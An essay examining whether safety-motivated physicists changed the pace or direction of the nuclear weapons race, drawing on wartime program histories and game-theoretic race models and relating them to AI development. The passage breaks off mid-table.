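# Do Safety-Motivated Researchers Change the Pace or Direction of a Technology Race? The Evidence of the Nuclear Programs

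## The question, and the nuclear programs that test it

During the Second World War, five countries investigated whether they could turn nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, into a weapon. The United States succeeded in the summer of 1945, with British and Canadian help. Many of the physicists had joined because they feared the weapon. They expected Nazi Germany to build one and did not want it to be the only country that had one. Others refused to take part, or left. People have argued ever since about whether the physicists who joined out of fear made the world safer or only made the bomb arrive sooner. In 2026, people are having the same argument about those who join AI companies because they fear AI. The nuclear programs, from 1939 to the arms control of the 1980s, left an unusually full record against which to test both sides of the argument.

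In late August 1939, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, had to choose whether to work on an atomic bomb. On a visit to Warsaw, he told his mentor, Ludwik Wertenstein, that he thought a uranium bomb was feasible. In a memoir excerpted in Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*, Rotblat recalled that Wertenstein said he would never do such work himself but left the decision to Rotblat's conscience. Back in Liverpool, Rotblat repeated his argument to his superior, James Chadwick, according to the CERN Courier. War broke out two days after his return, and Poland fell within weeks. In a 1989 interview quoted by the Nuclear Museum, Rotblat described the "mental torture" of deciding. He could have stayed away from the work, as Wertenstein would have, or kept the idea to himself. By November, fear of a German bomb had persuaded him to go ahead,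 and he went on to lead experiments on whether a uranium bomb would work.

Rotblat was a safety-motivated researcher, meaning someone whose main reason for working on a dangerous technology, or for refusing to, is to prevent its worst outcome. In 1939, the worst outcome physicists had in mind was a Nazi monopoly on the bomb, though those inside the programs later worried about accidents too. Rotblat's remedy was deterrence, and he wrote in *Rotblat Account* that until 1944 he had thought of the work as a way to prevent a Nazi victory. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, reasoned the same way in March 1940. They told the British government that no shelter could protect people from a German bomb, that the best reply was the threat of a similar one, and that Britain should therefore start production quickly even if it never meant to attack with it. Germany never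 had a bomb, so the outcome they feared did not happen, but how much the Allied physicists contributed to that is a separate question.

Three claims about people in Rotblat's position need testing:

- Joining shapes direction. Direction means how people design, use, share and govern a technology once it is coming. On this view a careful participant can change some of that from inside.
- Joining only quickens the pace. Pace means when a capability arrives, in the leading program and in its rivals. On this view the careful participant adds skill to the project and little else.
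- Abstaining slows others. Abstention means declining to join, leaving, or refusing a particular line of work, alone or as a group. On this view a project that cannot get the people it needs finishes later, and its rivals feel less pressure to hurry.

The claims about pace and direction would be compatible without the word "only", since a physicist could both hasten a bomb and improve the rules for it. All three claims are also counterfactual, because they concern what would have happened if a person or group had acted differently. Showing that Rotblat worked on the bomb, or that someone else refused, doesn't settle any of them by itself. We also need some physics to work out what the project would have looked like otherwise.

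### How a fission bomb works

When a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones. This fission releases about 200 million electron volts of energy, nearly a hundred million times as much as the few electron volts per molecule released by burning paper (Nagamiya, 2026, *The Atomic Bomb*). Each fission also frees two or three neutrons, about 2.5 on average, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. If every neutron split another nucleus, the number of fissions would grow to 2.5ⁿ after n steps, and about sixty steps would be enough to split a whole kilogram of uranium. In practice some neutrons escape, and the reaction dies out unless there is enough material together. The minimum amount is called the critical mass.

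Natural uranium will not work in a bomb. Only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier isotope that tends to absorb neutrons without splitting (Reed 2020, *Piles of piles*). That leaves two routes to a bomb.

One route to a bomb is to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235. Isotopes of the same element behave alike in chemical reactions, so engineers have to exploit a difference in mass of little more than one percent and repeat the separation many times in enormous plants. Once they have enough uranium-235, the bomb itself is fairly simple. A charge fires one piece of uranium down a barrel into another. The design has to rely on the fast neutrons that fission produces, because with slowed neutrons the heat would push the uranium apart before the reaction had finished.

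The other route to a bomb uses a reactor, which wartime physicists called a pile. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 so much more readily than uranium-238 absorbs them that a controlled chain reaction can run even in natural uranium. To slow the neutrons, builders spread lumps of uranium through a moderator such as graphite or heavy water. While the reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it from the used fuel. But plutonium from a reactor contains an isotope that splits spontaneously and would start the chain reaction too early in a gun-type bomb, so the designers had to use implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium inward with precisely timed explosives.

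The United States pursued both routes at once. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calculates that the uranium bomb cost about three times as much as the plutonium bomb and that its plants yielded fewer weapons. The uranium route mostly required money and unskilled labor, and one more physicist adds little to either. By contrast, Ord doubts that implosion would have been ready in time without three particular experts, John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. If individuals changed the pace anywhere, they more likely did so on problems like implosion than in the enrichment plants.

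### Five wartime programs

Germany started its nuclear program early. In April 1939 physicists wrote separately to the education ministry and the War Office about the possibilities of fission, and within days of the outbreak of war the army had taken over the work. The army lost interest when the invasion of the Soviet Union bogged down, and in December 1941 it decided to cut its funding sharply and hand control to a civilian research council. Reed recounts that on June 6, 1942, Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist, advised the munitions minister Albert Speer that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some construction, including a bunker for a large reactor, but not a crash program, one with very large resources and orders to finish as early as possible. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp,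 de Klerk and Reed, 2026) cites an estimate of 10 million marks for the whole wartime effort, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate. When Allied troops captured the last German pile in April 1945, it had never sustained a chain reaction. Historians still argue about why the work stalled.

The British government responded to Frisch and Peierls by setting up a committee, code-named MAUD, which concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. A secret program named Tube Alloys followed. German bombing and strained finances made large enrichment plants impractical in Britain, according to Nagamiya, so the British came to rely on American industry, and from 1943 a group of their scientists worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory in New Mexico. The committee was roughly right about the physics but badly underestimated the cost. It estimated that a plant producing ten uranium bombs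 a year would cost $20 million, while the American plants cost more than forty times as much, according to Ord.

The American program stayed small for longer than its reputation suggests. In March 1939 the Navy gave $1,500 toward Enrico Fermi's neutron research at Columbia University. That autumn, after President Roosevelt received a warning letter signed by Albert Einstein, the military added $6,000 for graphite and other supplies. Ord puts spending up to the autumn of 1942 at $15 million. The Army then took over the program, which became known as the Manhattan Project, and General Leslie Groves became its head that September. Over the next three years the government spent more than a hundred times as much as it had in the previous three. The total by the end of August 1945 was $1.83 billion, about three-quarters of one percent of a year's national output, or nine days of American war spending.

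The workforce peaked at 125,310 in mid-1944, but turnover was so high that the total number of workers was much larger. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that it took about 485,000 people to make the wartime bombs, or one American in every 250. A small share of them were scientists. Nobody counted the scientists carefully, but Ord reports an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000. The first test took place in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, and in early August American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

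The Soviet Union had an official program from 1939, but made it a much lower priority when Germany invaded in 1941. The program resumed in 1943 with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, and spies in Britain and the United States gave it a great deal of information. After Hiroshima the government expanded it enormously. Wellerstein has seen estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the whole Soviet effort, a share of the population similar to that of the American effort. The first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949.

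Japan never came close to a nuclear weapon. It ran two small projects because its army and navy would not work together. The army authorized research at Yoshio Nishina's laboratory near Tokyo in April 1941. The navy's project, under Bunsaku Arakatsu in Kyoto, began in 1942–43 with less than $80,000, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016). Neither project found enough uranium. A navy committee concluded in 1943 that Japan would need ten years to build a bomb and that neither Germany nor the United States could finish one during the war. In April 1945 Allied bombs destroyed the army project's separation apparatus.

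One of the five programs produced a bomb before the war ended. The others that eventually built one took much longer, and all of them went on to build thermonuclear (hydrogen) bombs, which draw much of their energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the first fission bombs. Most of the dates below come from OSTI's *Nuclear Proliferation (1949-Present)*, a US Department of Energy history.

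| Country | First fission test | First thermonuclear test | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | August 1953 (partial) or November 1955 | 4.0 or 6.2 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 |

India first tested a fission device in May 1974 and Pakistan in May 1998, according to the Arms Control Association. The Soviet entry has two dates because the 1953 bomb used fusion to boost a mainly fission explosion, while the 1955 bomb was a true thermonuclear weapon. The American lead in hydrogen bombs was therefore nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test one counts. Anyone who says that a scientist's decision sped up or slowed the race has to specify which milestone it moved.

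### How far the history can be trusted

Ord describes the wartime race as "something of a natural experiment", since all five powers attempted the same thing and ran into different obstacles. Comparing them is useful. For example, British and Soviet physicists worked out for themselves that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, but the American program overlooked the idea for two years, so it was not as inevitable as it looks in hindsight. The five projects were far from independent, though. The Americans learned about fast neutrons from the British, the Soviets learned about plutonium from spies, and fear of Germany drove both Allied programs. Only one project finished during the war. These are too few cases to support a general law, and Ord, who wrote partly with AI in mind, warns against fitting expectations too closely to this one race.

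The records are also uneven. Reed, who set out to count every early reactor experiment, could find no detailed description of the ones Samuel Allison began in Chicago before Fermi arrived, and Western historians have always had the most trouble with the Soviet side. Famous people left far more records, and Ord concedes that his list of influential individuals, which runs from the physicist Leo Szilard to Winston Churchill, probably favors people whose actions were easy to observe and people who turned out to matter. He thinks some of them may have shifted the date of a working bomb by a year or more, but this is a judgment rather than a measurement. The problem is worse for abstention, because a physicist who quietly declined an invitation may have left no record.

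Much of the evidence about motives comes from memory, too. Rotblat wrote about forty years later that scientists with a social conscience had been a minority. He may have been right, but nobody asked the scientists at the time. According to the CERN Courier, even Rotblat's own departure from Los Alamos in December 1944, the best-known act of abstention in this history, was far more complicated than the usual story.

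Historians can disagree even when they have good documents. The American historian Mark Walker studied some 400 secret German reports after their declassification and argues that the German scientists did try to build a bomb, in the sense that they worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues draw on the same reports and reply that no bomb program started, since nobody in the German project worked out how such a weapon would function. This disagreement matters a good deal for the claim that abstaining slows a race. If no program started, the scientists may have chosen not to begin one, or nobody may have asked them to.

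## How one more careful participant can change a race

When a scientist stays away from a project, someone else may do the same work. The more replaceable the scientist is, the less their joining or abstaining can change the pace of a race.

Losing an average member of a large staff delays a project very little, even if nobody replaces them. Suppose 8,000 scientists, the middle of the range Ord reports for the Manhattan Project, work on a bomb for three years, and a 1 percent rise in staff brings completion forward by 0.5 percent of that time. The 0.5 percent is only a guess, but extra staff usually speed up work less than proportionally. One scientist is 0.0125 percent of the staff, so losing one delays the bomb by 0.00625 percent of three years, or about an hour and forty minutes. If the project finds a substitute who is nine-tenths as useful, the delay shrinks to ten minutes. If a hundred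 average scientists left at once without replacement, the bomb would come about a week later.

A replaceable scientist can't have changed the timing of the bomb by much, whether by joining out of fear or by refusing to join. Such a scientist may have had more effect on the program's direction, because a substitute with the same skills might not have raised the same objections.

Some contributions are much scarcer than average, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones. In the six years before news of fission spread, only two physicists, Leo Szilard and Lev Landau, had thought of a neutron chain reaction. After the news came out in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week, according to Ord. By then, no single physicist was necessary to the idea. A workable design for a uranium centrifuge, by contrast, remained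 scarce. American, British and Soviet engineers all gave up on centrifuges during the war, but small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made them work afterward with fairly minor changes, and they proved about fifty times as efficient as the other enrichment methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams had committed to a basic design too early. One engineer with a better design could have saved more time than a thousand extra technicians. So could someone who got a stalled decision moving, as the physicist Mark Oliphant did in 1941 when he brought a neglected British report to the attention of American scientists.

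For people like these, the effect on pace could be months or more. Whether that makes a disaster more likely depends on which team they help and how the other teams respond.

### A model of the race

The best-known attempt to work this out is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They had AI in mind, but they meant the model to cover any technology race in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

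Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's technology works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

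Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the second team. It has no reason to overtake as long as

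(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place. It therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, the lead divided by enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it as a limiting case of a more general model.

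The enmity in this formula is the second team's. This makes no difference in the published model, where all teams have the same enmity. Armstrong and colleagues mention letting enmity vary between teams as a possible refinement but do not work it out. That refinement is useful here because it can represent a careful participant, a team that wouldn't much mind if someone else succeeded first.

If two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the lead is 0.4, so the leader's safety is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. The table shows what happens when a third team enters. Each team behind the leader sets its own limit on the leader's safety, and the lowest limit applies.

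| Third team | Lowest limit on the leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, from the team at 0.4 | 20% |
| Capability 0.7, enmity 0.5 | 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, from the entrant | 80% |
| Capability 0.7, enmity 0.1 | 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, from the team at 0.4 | 20% |
| Capability 0.9, enmity 0.1 | 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, from the team at 0.8 | 80% |

The careful entrant at 0.7 leaves the risk unchanged. In this model, no entrant that starts behind the leader can lower the risk, however careful it is. An entrant must also be very careful to avoid raising it, because any enmity above 0.125 increases the risk. At an enmity of 0.25, half that of the other teams, the risk is 60 percent.

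The careful entrant at 0.9 does worse because it is in front with a hostile team close behind, so it has to give up most of its precautions to keep its lead. It would need a capability of 1.2 to bring the risk down to 20 percent. With enmity 0.1, it values the original race at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and its own victory at only 0.2, so by its own standards it should have stayed out. But once it has entered, it always prefers to win, because whatever safety the team at 0.8 chooses, the entrant can beat it while being at least as safe. This is an argument for abstention even if the entrant is careful and sincere.

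But most of the wartime physicists joined an existing team, which the model treats differently. In the original two-team race, the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent if new recruits raise the leader's capability from 0.8 to 0.85, and rises to 30 percent if they add the same amount to the team at 0.4, regardless of how careful the recruits are.

In the model, Rotblat in 1939 counts as an entrant with very high enmity, because he feared a rival's success, in his case a Nazi monopoly. Someone who mainly fears an accident has low enmity toward a competent rival. Both are safety-motivated researchers, but a second-placed team of people like Rotblat would force the leader to cut its precautions, while a team of people who mainly fear accidents would not. Relations between Britain and the United States were closer to the low-enmity case. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the American government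 would have taken fewer risks if its rival had been Britain instead of Germany.

### More teams and more information

In the example, every team knows how capable the others are. The wartime programs knew much less than that. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill largely decides the race and that skimping on safety gains a team relatively little. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

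| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5, maximum 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1, maximum 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 78% | 86% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is safer for them to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the conditions. If teams know only their own, the winner takes large risks only when it is weak, which requires all the others to be weak too. If all capabilities are public, the winner takes large risks whenever the top two teams are close. As skill matters more, it becomes rare for all teams to be weak faster than it becomes rare for the top two to be close, so public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge.

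Adding teams raises the risk when all teams' capabilities are public and when no team knows any capability, even its own. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the risk, because they are less likely to all be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still think merging teams usually helps more.

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a team with a lower score sometimes finishes first. They call a race decisive when a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. In their version, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, but public information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races. In other races, the benefit of showing weak teams that they are far behind outweighs the danger of showing close rivals how close they are. They also find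 that a team more concerned about disasters takes fewer precautions when its rival is careless than when its rival is also careful.

They use the missile race of the late 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Secrecy may well explain how the buildup started, but the United States had produced more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them after it learned how few the Soviet Union had.

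A narrow lead is always dangerous in the original model, but not in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) that lets states wait and learn. In each period, a state either deploys a version of the technology or waits until it understands the technology better. The most dangerous state is a hostile one that is behind but still has a fair chance of winning with a cruder version, because it may gamble. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and may become more cautious. But if a state was too weak or not hostile enough to gamble, catching up makes the race more dangerous. The pattern holds with three or more states, and higher enmity never lowers the risk in any of these cases.

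There is a little evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so one player's caution could affect the other's. But the participants were playing a game, and a government at war may behave differently.

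In some newer work, a careful participant has more influence. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a certain number, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains, in an account by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals slow down too. A public project that puts safety first can have a similar effect. The careful entrant at 0.9 could not make such a commitment.

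### What the model leaves out

The model of Armstrong and colleagues determines who finishes first but not when, so it can't be used to test the claim that careful people only make a technology arrive sooner. In the model, a disaster is an accident that harms everyone, not deliberate use of the technology, so the bombing of Hiroshima would count as a success. The model therefore covers only part of what the physicists feared, and it omits several ways they might have changed the outcome.

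**Agreements.** Armstrong and colleagues recommend agreements between teams but do not model them. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares other technical knowledge with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. Such a deal can sometimes avoid a race, and both sides keep to it out of self-interest.

Whether rivals can stop without a formal agreement depends on what they can see. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, note that the original model can't address this question because teams choose only once. In their model, two firms raise the risk of disaster as they develop a technology, and each decides when to stop for good. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, they may race until disaster strikes. If they have too little trust in each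 other's rationality, they always race until disaster. Faster detection isn't always better, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where firms can pause and resume, they find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. So information that encourages corner-cutting in a single contest can make restraint possible when rivals can react to each other.

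**Shared safety methods.** In the original model, a precaution always slows the team that takes it and protects only that team. A scientist who found a precaution that barely slowed the work and published it could make every team safer. But small safety improvements can also backfire. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with enmity at 0.3, all states deploy the most powerful version they have if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 percent. Just above that level, the state that is behind can hold back. Lowering the chance from 18 to 16 percent can therefore raise the total risk, because the state that was holding back now deploys too. Larger improvements, or improvements to something that everyone was going to deploy anyway, do reduce the risk.

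The model holds each team's capability fixed, so it leaves out leaks from the leader to its rivals. Soviet spies obtained such leaks from the American bomb program. In the two-team example, a leak that raised the follower's capability from 0.4 to 0.6 would triple the risk, from 20 to 60 percent. A physicist who joined the leading program to preserve its lead could therefore help shrink that lead if the work leaked.

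**Persuasion.** A participant who convinced the follower that losing would be slightly less bad, lowering its enmity from 0.5 to 0.4, would eliminate the risk in the same example. Persuasion can also create a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they take each state's budget and entry into the race as given, although most states have never had a nuclear weapons program. The physicists who alerted their governments in 1939 and 1940 may have affected the race most at that point, before there were large programs to join.

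## How fear of a rival started the crash programs

In 1939 most nuclear physicists saw no need to warn anyone about a fission weapon. According to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), they thought it was too distant to consider carefully, and that the next generation would build it if anyone did. The few who went to the American government were mostly refugees. Henry Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, that a small foreign-born group around Leo Szilard drove the early search for support, and that American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they hardly realized what needed doing.

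### The letter and the Uranium Committee

In July 1939 Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Eugene Wigner, took their worries to Albert Einstein. Einstein (1939) told President Roosevelt in a letter he signed on August 2 that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium might soon be possible. He thought it conceivable, "though much less certain", that this would lead to bombs, and that a single bomb carried in by boat could destroy a whole port (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). His evidence about Germany was thin. The Germans had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines they had taken over, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium experiments.

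The economist Alexander Sachs took the matter to Roosevelt that autumn, who appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. It met on October 21, with Szilard, Wigner and Edward Teller attending. Its report mentioned a bomb as a possibility and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. Progress was then very slow. In April 1940 the members heard that a large section of the Berlin institute was now working on uranium. They generally agreed that the work should go faster, but made no definite recommendation because they were waiting for graphite measurements from Columbia University. By November 1940, according to Smyth, only about $3,200 of the military's first $6,000 had been spent on graphite and cadmium.

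In June 1940 the committee came under the new National Defense Research Committee, run by the engineer Vannevar Bush. Its first contract, for $40,000, followed in November. A year later it had approved sixteen projects totaling about $300,000, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars. Two years after Einstein's warning, the United States was still studying whether a bomb was feasible.

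### The British case for a counter-threat

In March 1940, two refugees in Britain, Frisch and Peierls, made a much more specific case. They calculated in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) that a bomb would need only about a pound of uranium-235. Physicists had previously thought it would take tons, according to *Crucial?* (Lee, 2022), a history of the British contribution.

Frisch and Peierls had no information that anyone else had thought of the idea, and they considered it quite possible that nobody in Germany had. But all the relevant data had been published, and a separation plant might be too small to attract attention. They suggested watching German uranium purchases and the movements of Klaus Clusius, a Munich professor who had invented what they considered the best separation method. They did not propose waiting to find out whether Germany was working on a bomb. Separating enough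 uranium would take at least several months, so a country that started only after learning of a German bomb would start too late. They wanted a bomb to threaten Germany with, and warned that it would probably kill so many civilians that it might be unsuitable for Britain to use.

Their estimate of a pound was far too low. Wellerstein points out in *The Manhattan Project* that the Germans came closer to the right figure. The mistake helped start the Allied program because it led the people who most feared the bomb to think it would be much easier to build than it was.

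As enemy aliens, Frisch and Peierls had little access to government. They gave the paper to Mark Oliphant, the head of their department in Birmingham, and through him it reached the group that became the MAUD Committee. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that its members had begun "with more skepticism than belief". By July 1941 they thought that 25 pounds of uranium would make an effective bomb and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. They recommended giving the work the highest priority.

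The committee had little more evidence about Germany than Frisch and Peierls had. It knew that the Germans had gone to great trouble to get heavy water, but its members had come to think heavy water would be of little use in this war. They assumed, however, that any capable physicist would arrive at the British approach. They also gave a reason for building the bomb that did not depend on Hitler. They wrote that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended first, because no nation would risk being without such a decisive weapon.

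That summer, Winston Churchill became the first national leader to approve a nuclear weapons program, although he remarked that he was "quite content with the existing explosives". Britain could not easily afford the factories, so the next step depended on persuading the Americans.

### How the Americans changed their minds

Briggs put the British report in a drawer until Oliphant came looking for it, but Briggs was not the only American to receive it. Bush and his colleague James Conant received a draft in July 1941 from their office in London, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Oliphant arrived in August, officially to discuss radar. When he found that Briggs had not shown the British findings to the American scientists, he began telling people himself. Szilard later said that Congress ought to create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one.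 In late September, Oliphant took the Frisch-Peierls memorandum to Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, at Berkeley. Lawrence and several other physicists pressed for a larger program.

Meanwhile an American review was moving more slowly in the same direction. In May 1941 Arthur Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee*, written on behalf of a National Academy of Sciences committee, recommended six months of intensified effort. In July Bush's organization approved another $267,000. The committee's third report, which the National Academy of Sciences (1941) received on November 6, directly addressed a uranium-235 bomb and suggested that such weapons might dominate military action within a few years. Smyth treats it as an independent check on the British conclusions because the committee never received the British report. But the check was not fully independent, because Lawrence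 sat on the committee and had by then heard the British case from Oliphant.

On October 9, before that report was finished, Bush summarized the British findings for Roosevelt, who agreed to expand the work and restrict discussion of policy to six people, including himself. The reorganization followed in December, but the aim was still only to build pilot plants and prove that the methods worked. In 1942 Bush and Conant recommended an all-out effort, and Roosevelt approved it, apparently without consulting anyone else. The Army took over the project. Bush expected it to cost $400 million and to produce bombs around the start of 1945. It cost about five times that much and produced them a few months later than he expected.

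One reason for the recommendation was technical promise. Wellerstein writes that another was a sincere belief that Germany might already be ahead. Germany decided against a crash program that same year.

The spending shows how late the change came. Ord counts $15 million for the first three years, less than a hundredth of what the next three cost. The Uranium Committee had approved only about $300,000 by November 1941, so most of the rest was probably spent over the following year, after Roosevelt had heard the British case. In 1944 the Army spent an average of $2.5 million a day, enough to match the first three years' spending in six days and everything the committee approved in its first two years in about three hours.

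### What the scientists' advocacy changed

Popular histories tend to credit Einstein. Time, for example, follows the story of his signature with "Thus the Manhattan Project was born."

In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Katja Grace asked Wellerstein in 2014 whether the letter had really been so influential. He doubted that the date of the bomb would have changed much without it. Sachs already knew about fission and was steering Roosevelt toward coordinating the research. The Naval Research Laboratory was also looking into it, and Wellerstein thinks some part of the government would have set up a similar committee by 1940. In any case, the Americans had concluded by about 1941 that a bomb was probably too difficult to justify the effort. He acknowledged that the committee might have kept a few scientists on uranium who would otherwise have gone into other war work. Grace's own study of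 Szilard reached a similar conclusion. *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, a summary by the study's publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration.

Ord gives Szilard more credit than Wellerstein does, and says he played the largest role in getting the American government involved. But Ord also calls the resulting commitment quite limited, so the two seem to disagree more about how much credit Szilard deserves than about whether the letter produced a crash program.

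Wellerstein thinks the impetus for the American crash program came from Britain. If he is right, safety-motivated researchers were still responsible, because the British case began with Frisch and Peierls, who were refugees like Szilard and feared a Nazi bomb as much as he did.

It is harder to say what the Americans would have done without the British report. Wellerstein thinks they could easily have made the same choice as the Germans. Bush and Conant understood how difficult enrichment would be and doubted that it deserved so many scarce scientists in wartime. But the Academy's committee was becoming more optimistic, partly because of new American measurements of uranium-235, and might have persuaded Bush a few months later. It could instead have produced another cautious report, since its November conclusions were more conservative than the British ones even after Lawrence had talked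 to Oliphant.

Oliphant's visit probably saved less time than the report itself. Bush already had the draft, and the chairman of the MAUD Committee gave Conant the official version on October 3, six days before the meeting with Roosevelt. Oliphant added the support of a group of prominent Americans. Ord lists Bush among the people who held the program back, while Wellerstein calls him probably the most important single person in getting it started. Both descriptions fit, because Bush was a skeptic until 1941 and afterward had the authority to turn the physicists' argument into a program. He was an administrator running a war effort, so there is no need to assume that he joined out of fear of the technology.

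Small changes in pace could have had large consequences. Wellerstein notes that the project only just produced three bombs by the summer of 1945. If it had taken a few months longer, the war might have ended before any were ready. Someone who brought the American decision forward by three months may therefore have affected whether Hiroshima was bombed.

The bomb program would have changed much more without the refugee scientists than without Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. A wartime plutonium bomb would have been in serious doubt, because Enrico Fermi led the reactor work and the three experts Ord considers essential to implosion were all born abroad. The simpler uranium bomb depended less on the émigrés. In August 1940 an American intelligence officer advised against employing Fermi, whom he wrongly took for a fascist, or Szilard, whom he wrongly described as "very pro-German". The New York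 Review of Books claims that nobody would have built the bomb if the government had followed this advice, which is too strong, because Soviet physicists had their own program and other Americans could have worked on reactors.

This question is partly about talent as well as motive, because some émigrés would have worked for the Allies whether or not they feared a German bomb. Lee asks an even narrower question, about the scientists Britain sent to America. She concludes that they contributed far more than their numbers would suggest, but that the Americans would have beaten Germany to the bomb without them. This is compatible with Wellerstein's conclusion, because most of those scientists arrived two years after the British report had influenced the American program.

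Critics argue that the physicists' advocacy and participation brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade. They reason that the United States would not have launched a crash program unless leading scientists had urged it and then volunteered for it, and that after the war, spending 0.4 percent of national output in a single year on an unproven weapon would have been much harder to justify. No other wartime power made a comparable effort, and spying on the American program later helped the Soviet Union catch up quickly. On this view, the first bomb might have come in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death in 1953, when governments might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it.

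The argument is weakest on peacetime. The MAUD Committee had already argued that no country would want to be without the bomb after the war, and the Cold War would have given governments another reason to build one. They also could have spent less per year, because much of the Manhattan Project's cost came from haste. The Army did not know which enrichment method would work, so it built competing plants at the same time, whereas a slower program could have tried the methods in turn. A delay of several years is therefore easier to defend than a delay of ten, although both figures are only judgments.

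If the bomb had come later, more countries would have been able to build it, because knowledge would have spread and costs would have fallen. Without an American head start, several might have finished at about the same time. No country would have had a monopoly to abuse, but several might have been racing with narrow leads, which is the most dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model. This would not obviously have been safer than what happened.

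The estimates look further apart than they are, because each removes something different:

| What changes | Estimated effect | Who makes the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No Einstein letter | Almost no change in the date | Wellerstein |
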